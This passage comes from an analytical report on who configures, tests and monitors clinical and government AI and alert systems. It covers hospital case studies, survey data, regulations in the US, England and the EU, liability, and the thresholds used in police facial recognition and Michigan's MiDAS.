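Nearly all the interviewees knew that models get worse as patients, equipment and medical practice change, but few worked at institutions with a proper system for detecting it. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was a rule to check at least once a year. Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, because several professions help to introduce a model but none is clearly responsible for maintaining it.

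They suggest that the vacuum may be partly strategic. Institutions are not always liable for harm they didn't know about, so they have a reason not to look. Interviews are a weak test of this because few people would admit to it, and a hospital with too few analysts would behave in much the same way. A better test would be whether monitoring improves when a hospital gets more staff but its legal position stays the same.

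In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, most participants thought that vendors and healthcare providers should both monitor the software, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Sharing responsibility doesn't ensure that the monitoring gets done, though, because if a contract doesn't say who checks what, each side can reasonably assume that the other is doing it.

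Two studies mentioned earlier also weaken the claim that these people are unstudied. The researchers who classified the 68 malfunctions interviewed some analysts, and Brunner and colleagues interviewed members of the VA's configuration councils. But the first group mainly collected faults, and the second spoke to people who decide what a system should contain, which is a different job from entering it.

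### Setting up the Duke sepsis alert

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is one of the few AI tools whose introduction researchers observed on site. The anthropologist Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation while the team was still developing it. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe the whole project, using 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and their own experience. Most of these researchers helped build the tool, so they had reason to see it favourably, although Elish, a co-author, had independent funding.

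Duke trained its own model instead of configuring a purchased one, but the team still had to choose a threshold, a recipient and a display, as a buyer would.

An earlier alert had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The designers of the new system therefore chose not to show its score to emergency doctors. Instead, nurses from the rapid response team watched a list on an iPad and phoned the doctor about each patient who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis. The doctor then decided whether to treat.

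Clinicians reviewed patient charts in several rounds before the team settled on a threshold of 60%. At that threshold the positive predictive value was only 20%, so the score was not a calibrated probability. A nurse who told a doctor that a patient had a 60% risk would have greatly overstated the risk.

The tool ran silently for three months while four of the clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. Connecting it to the record system took six months of weekly calls with the hospital's IT staff and the vendor. After launch, a committee met monthly to hear complaints and change the workflow, and the team released a new version of the screen after two months. The hospital also created a full-time job working with the clinicians and departments involved.

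During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time and unavailable for about 29 hours. One interruption was a failure to update the data, which is more dangerous than a blank screen because an old score looks like a current one. The team kept a large monitor in its office showing the live scores, partly to help it notice such problems.

The nurses added an unplanned step of reading the patient's chart before phoning a doctor, so that they could answer questions and put the score in context. Sendak and colleagues report that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time.

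*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) uses "repair work" to mean what people do to make a new system fit an organisation it has disrupted. At Duke, rapid response nurses did most of this work. They had to call doctors, who outranked them, about patients the nurses had not seen. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some emergency doctors did not see sepsis as a priority for their department and felt that the calls limited their discretion. The nurses worked out when and how to call so that doctors would listen.

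Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that care for sepsis patients had improved dramatically. Royer notes that the two wondered whether the nurses' calls alone had caused the improvement by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. If so, a hospital that copied the model and threshold but sent the alerts straight to doctors might get little benefit. To separate the effect of the calls from that of the model, Duke would have needed a comparison group in which nurses called about sepsis without using the model's scores.

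### Staff who prevent failures

People who work on a system locally also stop failures, as the Duke nurses did, which complicates any attempt to blame configuration staff. Some of the best evidence comes from UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses AI to draft notes from conversations with patients. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of diagnosis codes in its documentation fell from 79% to 35% in connection with a change to a template. UW Health detected the fall through monitoring that included dashboards and a weekly review. Staff then redesigned the template, trained users and changed how they introduced new templates.

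The template is part of the configuration, so configuration probably caused this failure as well as ending it. An incident study would record the bad template but could easily leave out the weekly review that limited the damage. Employees of the vendor co-wrote the original UW Health report, which is a reason for some caution about how well the monitoring worked.

Without monitoring, a fault can last much longer. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues about a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. Nobody in the IT department noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense. This is one person's recollection, and the system was not AI. But the case resembles the failure of the amiodarone alert at the Brigham, which someone also found by chance.

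Silent tests let staff find faults before any patient is at risk. At the Brigham they usually last a few weeks and sometimes a month. The editorial *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer process at SickKids in Toronto, for a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. The team ran the model silently on new patients, retrained it because the new data differed from the old, and tested it silently again. They also found problems of bias and feasibility this way. The same editorial describes a committee at the University of Wisconsin that had overseen ten AI introductions, two withdrawals and one decision not to go ahead.

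Local staff also adjust a tool after real users have tried it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' work and mark problems red, yellow or green. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the tool at first gave too many red alerts when part of a patient's history was missing. Penda's staff set the severity levels mostly through the prompt, the written instructions to the model. For instance, they added worked examples to the prompt so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. They also stopped the tool from running again when a clinician merely acknowledged an earlier alert.

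Changes to a prompt are harder to check than changes to a numerical threshold. An analyst can apply thresholds of 60 and 65 to old scores and count the cases that come out differently. Rewording an instruction may change how the model treats several kinds of case at once, so the analyst has to run the new prompt on a fixed set of past cases and compare every result.

Choosing who receives an algorithm's results can add or remove a check on its errors. Bailey and colleagues (2020) studied two English hospitals that introduced the same algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. One sent the results straight to the wards, and the other sent them to specialist nurses who could recognise a wrong diagnosis, according to *organising new technologies*, a web page about the research. According to the page, without such nurses, many patients would have to die before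 a hospital noticed that the algorithm had failed. This is a prediction, and a count of the errors the nurses corrected would be stronger evidence.

### Who deserves the credit

In several of these cases, users prevented the harm, and the configuration staff had only given them the chance. At Duke, the nurses decided to read the charts. *Caring for Computers*, a study of a teaching hospital in Taiwan, found that mainly nurses dealt with breakdowns on the spot, while managers and informatics staff made the decisions. The 2023 editorial calls the unseen labour that makes AI usable "ghost work" and attributes it to front-line clinical and administrative staff.

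That editorial also shows how easy it is to overlook analysts. It sorts the nine papers' 73 authors into seven fields of academic training, from engineering to ethics. None of these fields covers a vendor's certificate in building alerts, which may be an analyst's most relevant qualification.

Hidden work can also be a sign of poor configuration. If nurses must check every score against the chart, the threshold may be too low, or the screen may leave out information they need. But extra checking doesn't always mean more work overall. Wang and Wang describe a controlled study at a German eye clinic where an AI tool made documentation more efficient even though senior doctors still reviewed the notes. The need for revisions did not rise significantly.

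These success stories come mostly from academic hospitals that chose to publish their work, so we can't infer from them how often staff catch faults elsewhere. The failure studies mainly count the faults that got through, so they leave out most of those that staff caught. Suppose that 100 rule changes contain 10 faults and testing catches eight. A later review of the live system can find only the remaining two. If analysts at a second hospital made the same mistakes but did no testing, its live system would have all 10. Its configuration would look five times as bad, although the two hospitals differ only in their testing.

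### Training, consultants and sign-off

These studies offer little evidence on whether better training would help. *Achieving ACGME Clinical Informatics Fellowship Accreditation* describes how one American institution trains doctors who specialise in informatics. The institution pays for them to take Oracle Health's course in building parts of the record system, but the national accrediting body does not require such a course, so a doctor can complete an accredited fellowship without learning to build an alert. The paper does not compare trained and untrained builders, so whether this leads to more errors is unknown. Analysts do most of the building in any case.

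Outside consultants are also largely missing from this research. Neither Khan and Schnipper nor the survey of 20 academic centres lists any among its participants. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, includes commercial vendors among the groups that take part, along with IT, procurement and legal departments, but its participants describe doctors as the central actors. A consultant may work at dozens of hospitals and could carry good or bad settings from one to the next, which interviews at a single hospital would probably miss.

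The most important open question is how often analysts set clinical values without a clinician's approval. The interviews describe committees and change requests but don't establish how often approval is skipped, and employees might be reluctant to admit skipping it. An auditor could estimate the rate from a hospital's own records by drawing a random sample of the past year's changes to doses, age limits, thresholds and periods of silence, and looking for a matching approval for each. This would work only where the record system keeps old versions of its rules, and the Oregon hospital did not keep them.

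The auditor would also need to check whether the approval includes the value itself. A committee might approve "an alert for high doses" and leave the analyst to decide what counts as high. The change would be signed, but no clinician would have judged the dose that triggers the alert.

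## Surveys, standards and laws: who is expected to check

Few US rules require a hospital to record who chose an alert threshold or to test it, so a hospital that audited its alert settings for missing approvals would mostly be doing so by choice. National surveys roughly show how many hospitals test their models anyway.

### How many hospitals use predictive AI, and where they get it

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their IT every year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They estimate that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, which includes scores for a patient's risk of sepsis or a fall. Of those, 74% got at least some of it from their health record vendor, 68% got some from another company, and 55% had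 developed some themselves.

Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" AI is mostly commercial AI that hospitals have modified, for instance by rewriting a prompt. This is more plausible for generative AI than for risk scores, which usually have no prompt. The 55% is not a count of hospitals that configure their models, because the survey did not cover what hospitals had changed, and a hospital that had only changed a threshold might not call the result self-developed.

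The share of hospitals using predictive AI within their record system probably did not fall by 14 percentage points in a year, even though the survey figures are 71% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that funds the survey, left out hospitals that answered "don't know" when it reported the 2024 figure. The 2025 analysis counts them as non-users, and the two survey forms worded the question differently.

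In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 90% among customers of the leading vendor and 50% among customers of all other vendors.

### How many test it on their own patients

The latest published figures on testing are from the 2024 survey. The last column in the table below shows what remains after subtracting the answers that ONC reports.

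| Check using the hospital's own data | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | No models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

Very few hospitals that used predictive AI reported doing no testing. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because about one in five respondents could not say whether anyone had checked the models for bias, even though the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT.

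Published accounts of these surveys can seem to disagree because they count different answers. In 2023, 44% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29% had tested some or a few. Together these make 73%, a figure that would include a hospital that tested one model out of ten. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 44% of hospitals conducted local bias assessments, apparently counting only those that tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also counts only hospitals that tested most or all models.

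Even the narrower figure depends on what hospitals mean by testing. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) asks what share of models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It doesn't specify a method or a minimum number of patients, or ask who did the evaluation. A hospital could answer yes after running a model silently on 30,000 stays, or after receiving a vendor's report that nobody read. A hospital in a large group could also count a test at another hospital in the group, whose patients may differ from its own.

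The form has no question about thresholds either. It lists sensitivity and specificity, which depend on the threshold, as examples of accuracy, but a hospital that had calculated only an area under the curve could still answer yes. Michigan tested the first Epic sepsis model thoroughly and found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital with results that bad could also answer yes, because the question is whether a test took place.

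Nobody checks the survey answers, and managers have some reason to give reassuring ones, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on careful local validation than to an estimate of it. A better question would be which threshold the hospital uses and how many true cases it caught at that threshold last year.

### Who does the checking

In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI said an AI committee was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one group. ONC compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. The banking arrangement works only if each group has its own job, and the survey doesn't show whether hospitals divide the work this way. The survey also didn't offer vendors or consultants as possible answers, so it can't show how many hospitals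 rely on an integrator to do the testing.

Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test AI locally. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that Paige Nong and colleagues found local evaluation more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or had developed their own models. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody requires it. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, which is about software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, recommends independent local testing but says that most American healthcare organisations may not be able to do it.

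Any rule that relies on local testing has a problem, because a small hospital without data scientists is likely to keep the vendor's suggested threshold and is also the least able to find out that it doesn't suit its patients.

### The SAFER Guides

The SAFER Guides are federal checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their record systems. *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* (Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which has eight guides and 88 recommendations. The System Management guide covers configuration, validation and maintenance, and another guide covers the design and monitoring of decision support. Hospitals rate their progress on each recommendation on a five-point scale, and can tick a box to show that their record system lacks a necessary feature. That box separates the product's limits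 from the hospital's failings, much as question 1 of the attribution test does.

In 2022, the agency that runs Medicare began requiring hospitals in one of its programmes to attest every year that they had reviewed the guides. Under the requirement as Sittig and colleagues describe it, a hospital could rate itself "not implemented" on all 88 recommendations and still attest truthfully.

It is also uncertain how much following the guides would help. Sittig and colleagues say there is comparatively little scientific evidence on most configuration decisions, so they created their own scale for rating it. Expert consensus alone is enough for a "medium" rating. One earlier recommendation limited clinicians to one open patient chart at a time, but they dropped it after a large randomised trial failed to show that it reduced wrong-patient errors. Some of the remaining recommendations might also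 fail if tested in a trial.

AlHussainan and Alhuwail (2025), in *Bridging Global Frameworks and Local Practice*, asked teams at six public hospitals in Kuwait to complete an older version of the guides. The hospitals rated between 32% and 68% of the practices as fully implemented. They rated themselves much higher on system configuration (77% on average) than on clinical processes (43%). All six said that they fully test changes to hardware and software before launch and monitor them closely afterwards, but the researchers did not inspect the systems to confirm this. A self-assessment can find practices that a hospital knows it lacks, but it is much less likely to find a broken rule, as the Brigham's long-undetected faults suggest.

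### England's standard for deploying organisations

England has a more demanding rule, the standard DCB0160, which applies to health organisations that deploy and use health IT. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Under DCB0160, an organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician with suitable training. The organisation must also keep a log of hazards, decide how to control them, and explain in a safety case why the system is safe enough to use. It must repeat this process for later modifications.

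This process is well suited to handling the risk of a badly chosen threshold. A hospital could record in its hazard log that the alert may miss patients who are getting worse, what share of them it missed in testing, and who accepted that risk. Of all the rules described here, DCB0160 comes closest to making a hospital justify its settings. But it does not set an acceptable miss rate, so an organisation could follow the process carefully and still choose a bad threshold.

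The dalteparin overdose shows how compliance can fail. The standard was already in force, yet the trust may never have reassessed the system's safety before using it for children. One case is weak evidence about compliance across England. To measure that, an auditor would have to compare each trust's safety case with the settings now in use. Counting the trusts that have a safety case would not be enough, because this trust could have had a sound one for its adult wards.

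### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. Most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk, as do systems for triaging emergency patients.

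These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The deployer duties for most hospital alerts are therefore still more than a year and a half away.

A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule also covers any "other third party", which can include an outside integrator.

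Whether moving a threshold counts therefore depends largely on what the vendor's assessment covered in advance. If it covered every threshold from 20 to 60, a hospital that moves from 50 to 30 is still a deployer, because the vendor foresaw the change. If it covered only 50, the same move could make the hospital a provider. A vendor could reduce its own exposure by specifying a narrow range, even if many hospitals need to go outside it. A wide range would spare hospitals the provider's duties, but it would be safe only if the vendor had tested it carefully.

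The Act does not cover most of the failures that researchers have documented in alert logs. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The amiodarone alert was such a rule, so its failure would probably fall outside the Act even if it happened in Europe today.

### American rules on transparency and devices

In the United States, ONC certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the rule on predictive tools that began to apply in January 2025. Vendors had to give users 31 facts about each tool they supplied, including its intended population, known risks, training data and performance. They also had to manage the tool's risks.

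ONC is now withdrawing both requirements. It originally proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still makes the proposed cut to AI disclosures. Its publication date is 28 October (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*), so most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. The whole rule will save an estimated $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

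The law firm Reed Smith says that ONC justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a fair criticism of a rule less than two years old, since nobody had shown that the disclosures improved care. But a hospital could have used them to check whether the vendor had tested the model on patients like its own before choosing a threshold. Hospitals can still ask for this information in a contract, though a large hospital group is more likely to get it than a small independent hospital.

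According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision support. The disclosure rule applied to the software and never covered the settings those users chose for their hospital.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as medical devices. Congress exempted software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Many local alert rules are exempt because a doctor can easily see why an alert appeared. A risk score that combines dozens of measurements is harder to review.

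For software that does count as a device, the manufacturer needs FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated reviews by getting a plan for specific future changes approved in advance. A hospital that picks a threshold within the range on the device's label isn't changing the device. Anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or intended use can count as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. An integrator that altered a device for several hospitals could be a remanufacturer. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a hospital that altered software only for its own patients.

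| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Choice of threshold | Later change | Outside integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER Guides (US) | 2025 edition in use; a review is required, but following the advice mostly is not | Only through general advice on configuration and decision support | Advice on testing and maintenance | Not directly; the hospital assesses itself |
| DCB0160 (England) | In force | Yes, as a hazard to assess and control | Yes | Not directly; DCB0129 may apply if the integrator acts as a manufacturer |
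| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only through the duties to follow instructions and oversee use | Yes, if it is a substantial modification | Yes, if it makes such a modification |
| ONC certification (US) | AI disclosures end by 1 January 2027 | No | No | No, unless it develops certified software |
| FDA device rules | In force, with exemptions for much decision support | When the FDA reviews the device, but not the hospital's choice within the label | Yes for manufacturers; unclear for hospitals | Possibly, as a remanufacturer |

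Only DCB0160 clearly requires the organisation that sets a threshold to assess the risk and reassess it when changing the setting. None of the five rules requires an integrator to show that its staff can configure a system safely.

### Who is liable when a flawed rule harms a patient

If regulators don't check a setting in advance, a court may later have to decide who should have checked it. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) works through a hypothetical case under Australian law. A software engineer writes an alert that recommends a beta-blocker for heart attack patients who are not taking one. The drug database lists medicines that block both alpha and beta receptors separately, but the engineer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker list includes them. The alert recommends a second beta-blocker for a patient who is already taking one of these medicines. The doctor prescribes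 it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later.

Prictor concludes that the doctor would probably be liable, because decision support only offers advice and the law expects doctors to use their own judgement. A court would consider how likely an error was and how hard it would have been to check the patient's medicines. The doctor could call experts to defend the use of the software, but respected colleagues are unlikely to testify that relying on it completely is good practice. The patient's family would find it harder to sue the developer for negligence, because they would first have to prove that it owed the patient a duty of care.

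Part of this argument works against doctors, because the more widely known it is that alerts malfunction, the less reasonable it is for a doctor to trust one. Prictor cites the survey of medical information officers as evidence that errors are frequent, but the survey gives no failure rate. Nobody has that rate, which a doctor would need to decide whether to double-check an alert.

The case against the doctor is strongest when a visible alert gives bad advice that a quick look at the chart would expose. It is weaker when an alert fails to appear, because the doctor has no faulty recommendation to question, though they may still have a duty to remember an overdue test. Defaults are also a hard case, because doctors often don't notice how defaults influence them.

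Prictor leaves the hospital's liability aside, although she notes that it would matter in practice. It matters more if a hospital analyst, rather than the vendor's engineer, wrote the faulty rule, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital can also see, test and correct the rule, which the doctor usually cannot. Fear of liability may discourage hospitals from monitoring, but a court could counter that by treating a failure to monitor as negligence in itself.

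Vendors are best placed to compare faults across customers. If the same fault appears at ten hospitals, the vendor may be the only party able to notice the pattern and warn other hospitals. The vendor also decides whether its editing tool accepts an empty condition and whether drug lists update automatically. It seems harsh to blame a hospital for an automatic update like the one in the varenicline case unless the hospital had a practical way to review such changes.

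The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens the case against vendors. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if they had made it. This could include a hospital or an integrator, and lawyers will probably argue about which settings count as modifications.

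An integrator's legal position is often unclear because its contract is with the hospital, not the patient. A patient who sued it for negligence might have the same difficulty establishing a duty of care as one who sued a developer. The hospital could pay the patient and then try to recover the money from the integrator, but it would need to show who chose the setting. The VA would have struggled to show this for its unknown queue because the queue's approval was disputed.

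The hospital has the weakest excuse when its own staff chose the setting, because it had the authority to change it and the means to test it. The vendor should bear more of the blame for anything the hospital could not see or change. The doctor should be liable mainly for ignoring something on the screen that a reasonable colleague would have noticed. This division follows the attribution test fairly closely. However, courts consider legal duties as well as causes, and may well continue to put more of the burden on doctors.

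### Whether more sign-off would help

One response to unclear responsibility is to require a named person to approve every change. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, which concerns AI-assisted documentation, argues that changes to prompts, templates and thresholds each need local review and a record of versions. But approval takes time, and a bad alert keeps doing harm until a committee meets. At the Brigham, where committees meet monthly, updates could already take months.

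The Brigham's lead-test alert allows a rough estimate of both effects. If repairs had to wait for a monthly meeting, the average delay would be about 15 days. The broken alert failed to fire about 208 times a day, so the wait would have added roughly 3,100 missed alerts. But the fault lasted 850 days, and a reviewer who compared the edited rule with the old one might have noticed the stray conditions. Assuming every fault does the same harm per day, monthly approval would be worthwhile if it prevented one fault like this for every 57 repairs it delayed (850 ÷ 15).

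Approval is much harder to justify for faults that people notice quickly. If users would report a fault within 19 days, approval would have to prevent nearly one such fault for each repair it delayed, which is unlikely. Approval is therefore most valuable for changes that could silence an alert, and less useful for changes whose worst likely effect is extra pop-ups.

A hospital can also avoid much of the delay. Vanderbilt's change board meets twice a week, so the average wait for a meeting there should be about two days. A hospital could let staff restore the last approved version of a rule at once and explain why afterwards. A committee could also approve a range of settings in advance, much as the FDA does with planned changes to devices. If it approved any threshold between 55 and 70, an analyst who saw many false alarms could change the threshold the same afternoon, and would need new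 approval only to go outside that range.

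## Evidence from outside hospitals: public agencies, police and AI agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from hospitals, so some of it may be specific to medicine. Two well-documented government systems allow a partial check. The disputed setting in British police face searches was a threshold, and outside contractors did much of the setup of Michigan's unemployment fraud system. There is far less evidence about AI agents, which are language-model programs that carry out tasks themselves, such as answering customers or editing code.

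### The threshold for police face searches

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photos of people they have detained. The Police National Database returns a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Home Office bought Cognitec's matching algorithm, and police run about 25,000 searches a month. Two settings control the list, the maximum number of faces and the threshold, which here is the similarity score a photo needs to appear on it.

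The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photos. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any face scoring above the threshold was therefore a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False match, when not in the database | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
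|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 looks worthwhile, because it removes more than nine in ten false matches and loses only 1.6 percentage points of correct ones. Going on to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches but loses another 5.5 points of correct ones, and the loss is uneven across racial groups. At 0.90 the search found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

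Ratios can mislead about which threshold is fairer. The false match rate for Black women is roughly 100 times the rate for white women at a threshold of 0.80 and only about 5 times at 0.70. But at 0.70, nearly three quarters of searches for a Black woman who is not in the database return somebody else. Most false matches are to people in the same group as the person in the picture, so the people at risk are mainly other Black women whose photos are in the database.

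The effect also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 as if suspects had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women then made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they account for only about 1% of the arrests in the data it used.

Real searches probably produce different rates. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, while security cameras often produce blurred ones, and blur tends to lower the right person's score. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a lookalike.

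### A higher threshold, reversed within a month

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a potential match to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match.

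Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong person. But blurred pictures score lower, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. The council could have found out by checking how many matches were right in a sample that scored between the two thresholds. Counting only leads treats false matches as successes, much as some hospitals count an alert as a success if it fires as intended.

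The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's summary puts the share of correct matches "at the operational setting" at over 99%. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or below, because the share is that high only in this range in the laboratory's results. At those thresholds, the false match rate for Black women is at least 10%.

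CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of a police inspectorate's report, states that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. A lower threshold could explain the rise from 56%, but so could better pictures or a different way of counting.

### Whether officers catch the false matches

In its defence, the Home Office says two people check every match before anyone acts on it. Checking is hard because the algorithm picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. Some did too little checking before they acted, and in a small number of cases officers relied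 so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, problems that no threshold setting can fix.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is only mildly reassuring. CaraComp notes that police do not always log their searches, and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match.

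The threshold passes the first two questions of the attribution test, because the police could change it and the software applied it as they had set it. Question 3, whether another value would have worked better, is unusually close to an answer because the police tried one. It remains open only because nobody counted the correct matches lost at that value. The investigators who treated a match as proof share the fault under question 4. The algorithm causes the difference between groups, and the threshold determines how many people that difference affects.

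The threshold will matter even with a better algorithm. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national matching service, and says it can run without significant differences between groups at some settings. Someone still has to choose one of those settings and resist pressure to change it.

Outside bodies had little chance to object to the reversal. Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. It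 is unclear whether that body will see the thresholds.

Police publish more about live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold, the watchlist size, the number of faces seen and the number of alerts for each deployment at the port of Holyhead. Few hospitals publish similar figures for their alerts. One three-day deployment at a threshold of 0.64 scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts, which could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed or that the system missed someone who did.

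In London, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The resulting error rate of 0.5% doesn't count people the cameras missed. A threshold of 0.6 isn't necessarily laxer than the 0.80 on the national database, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Essex Police paused live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

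### Amazon's default of 80%

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU left the threshold for a match at Amazon's default of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that 80% was unsuitable for police work and recommended 99%.

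Amazon was probably right that a higher threshold would have prevented most of the false matches. But a customer who doesn't think about the threshold gets the default, not the recommended value, which is consistent with the hospital studies of defaults. One Oregon sheriff's office that used the software told reporters that it set no threshold. Amazon could have required police customers to choose a value before their first search, although they might still have chosen badly.

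### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was short of money, and the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). FAST Enterprises developed the software, and another contractor, CSG Government Solutions, helped introduce it.

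MiDAS compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system could automatically classify the case as fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. Treating silence as fraud was in effect a default, and it was very harmful because many people had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their accounts. The system also reviewed cases dating back to 2007.

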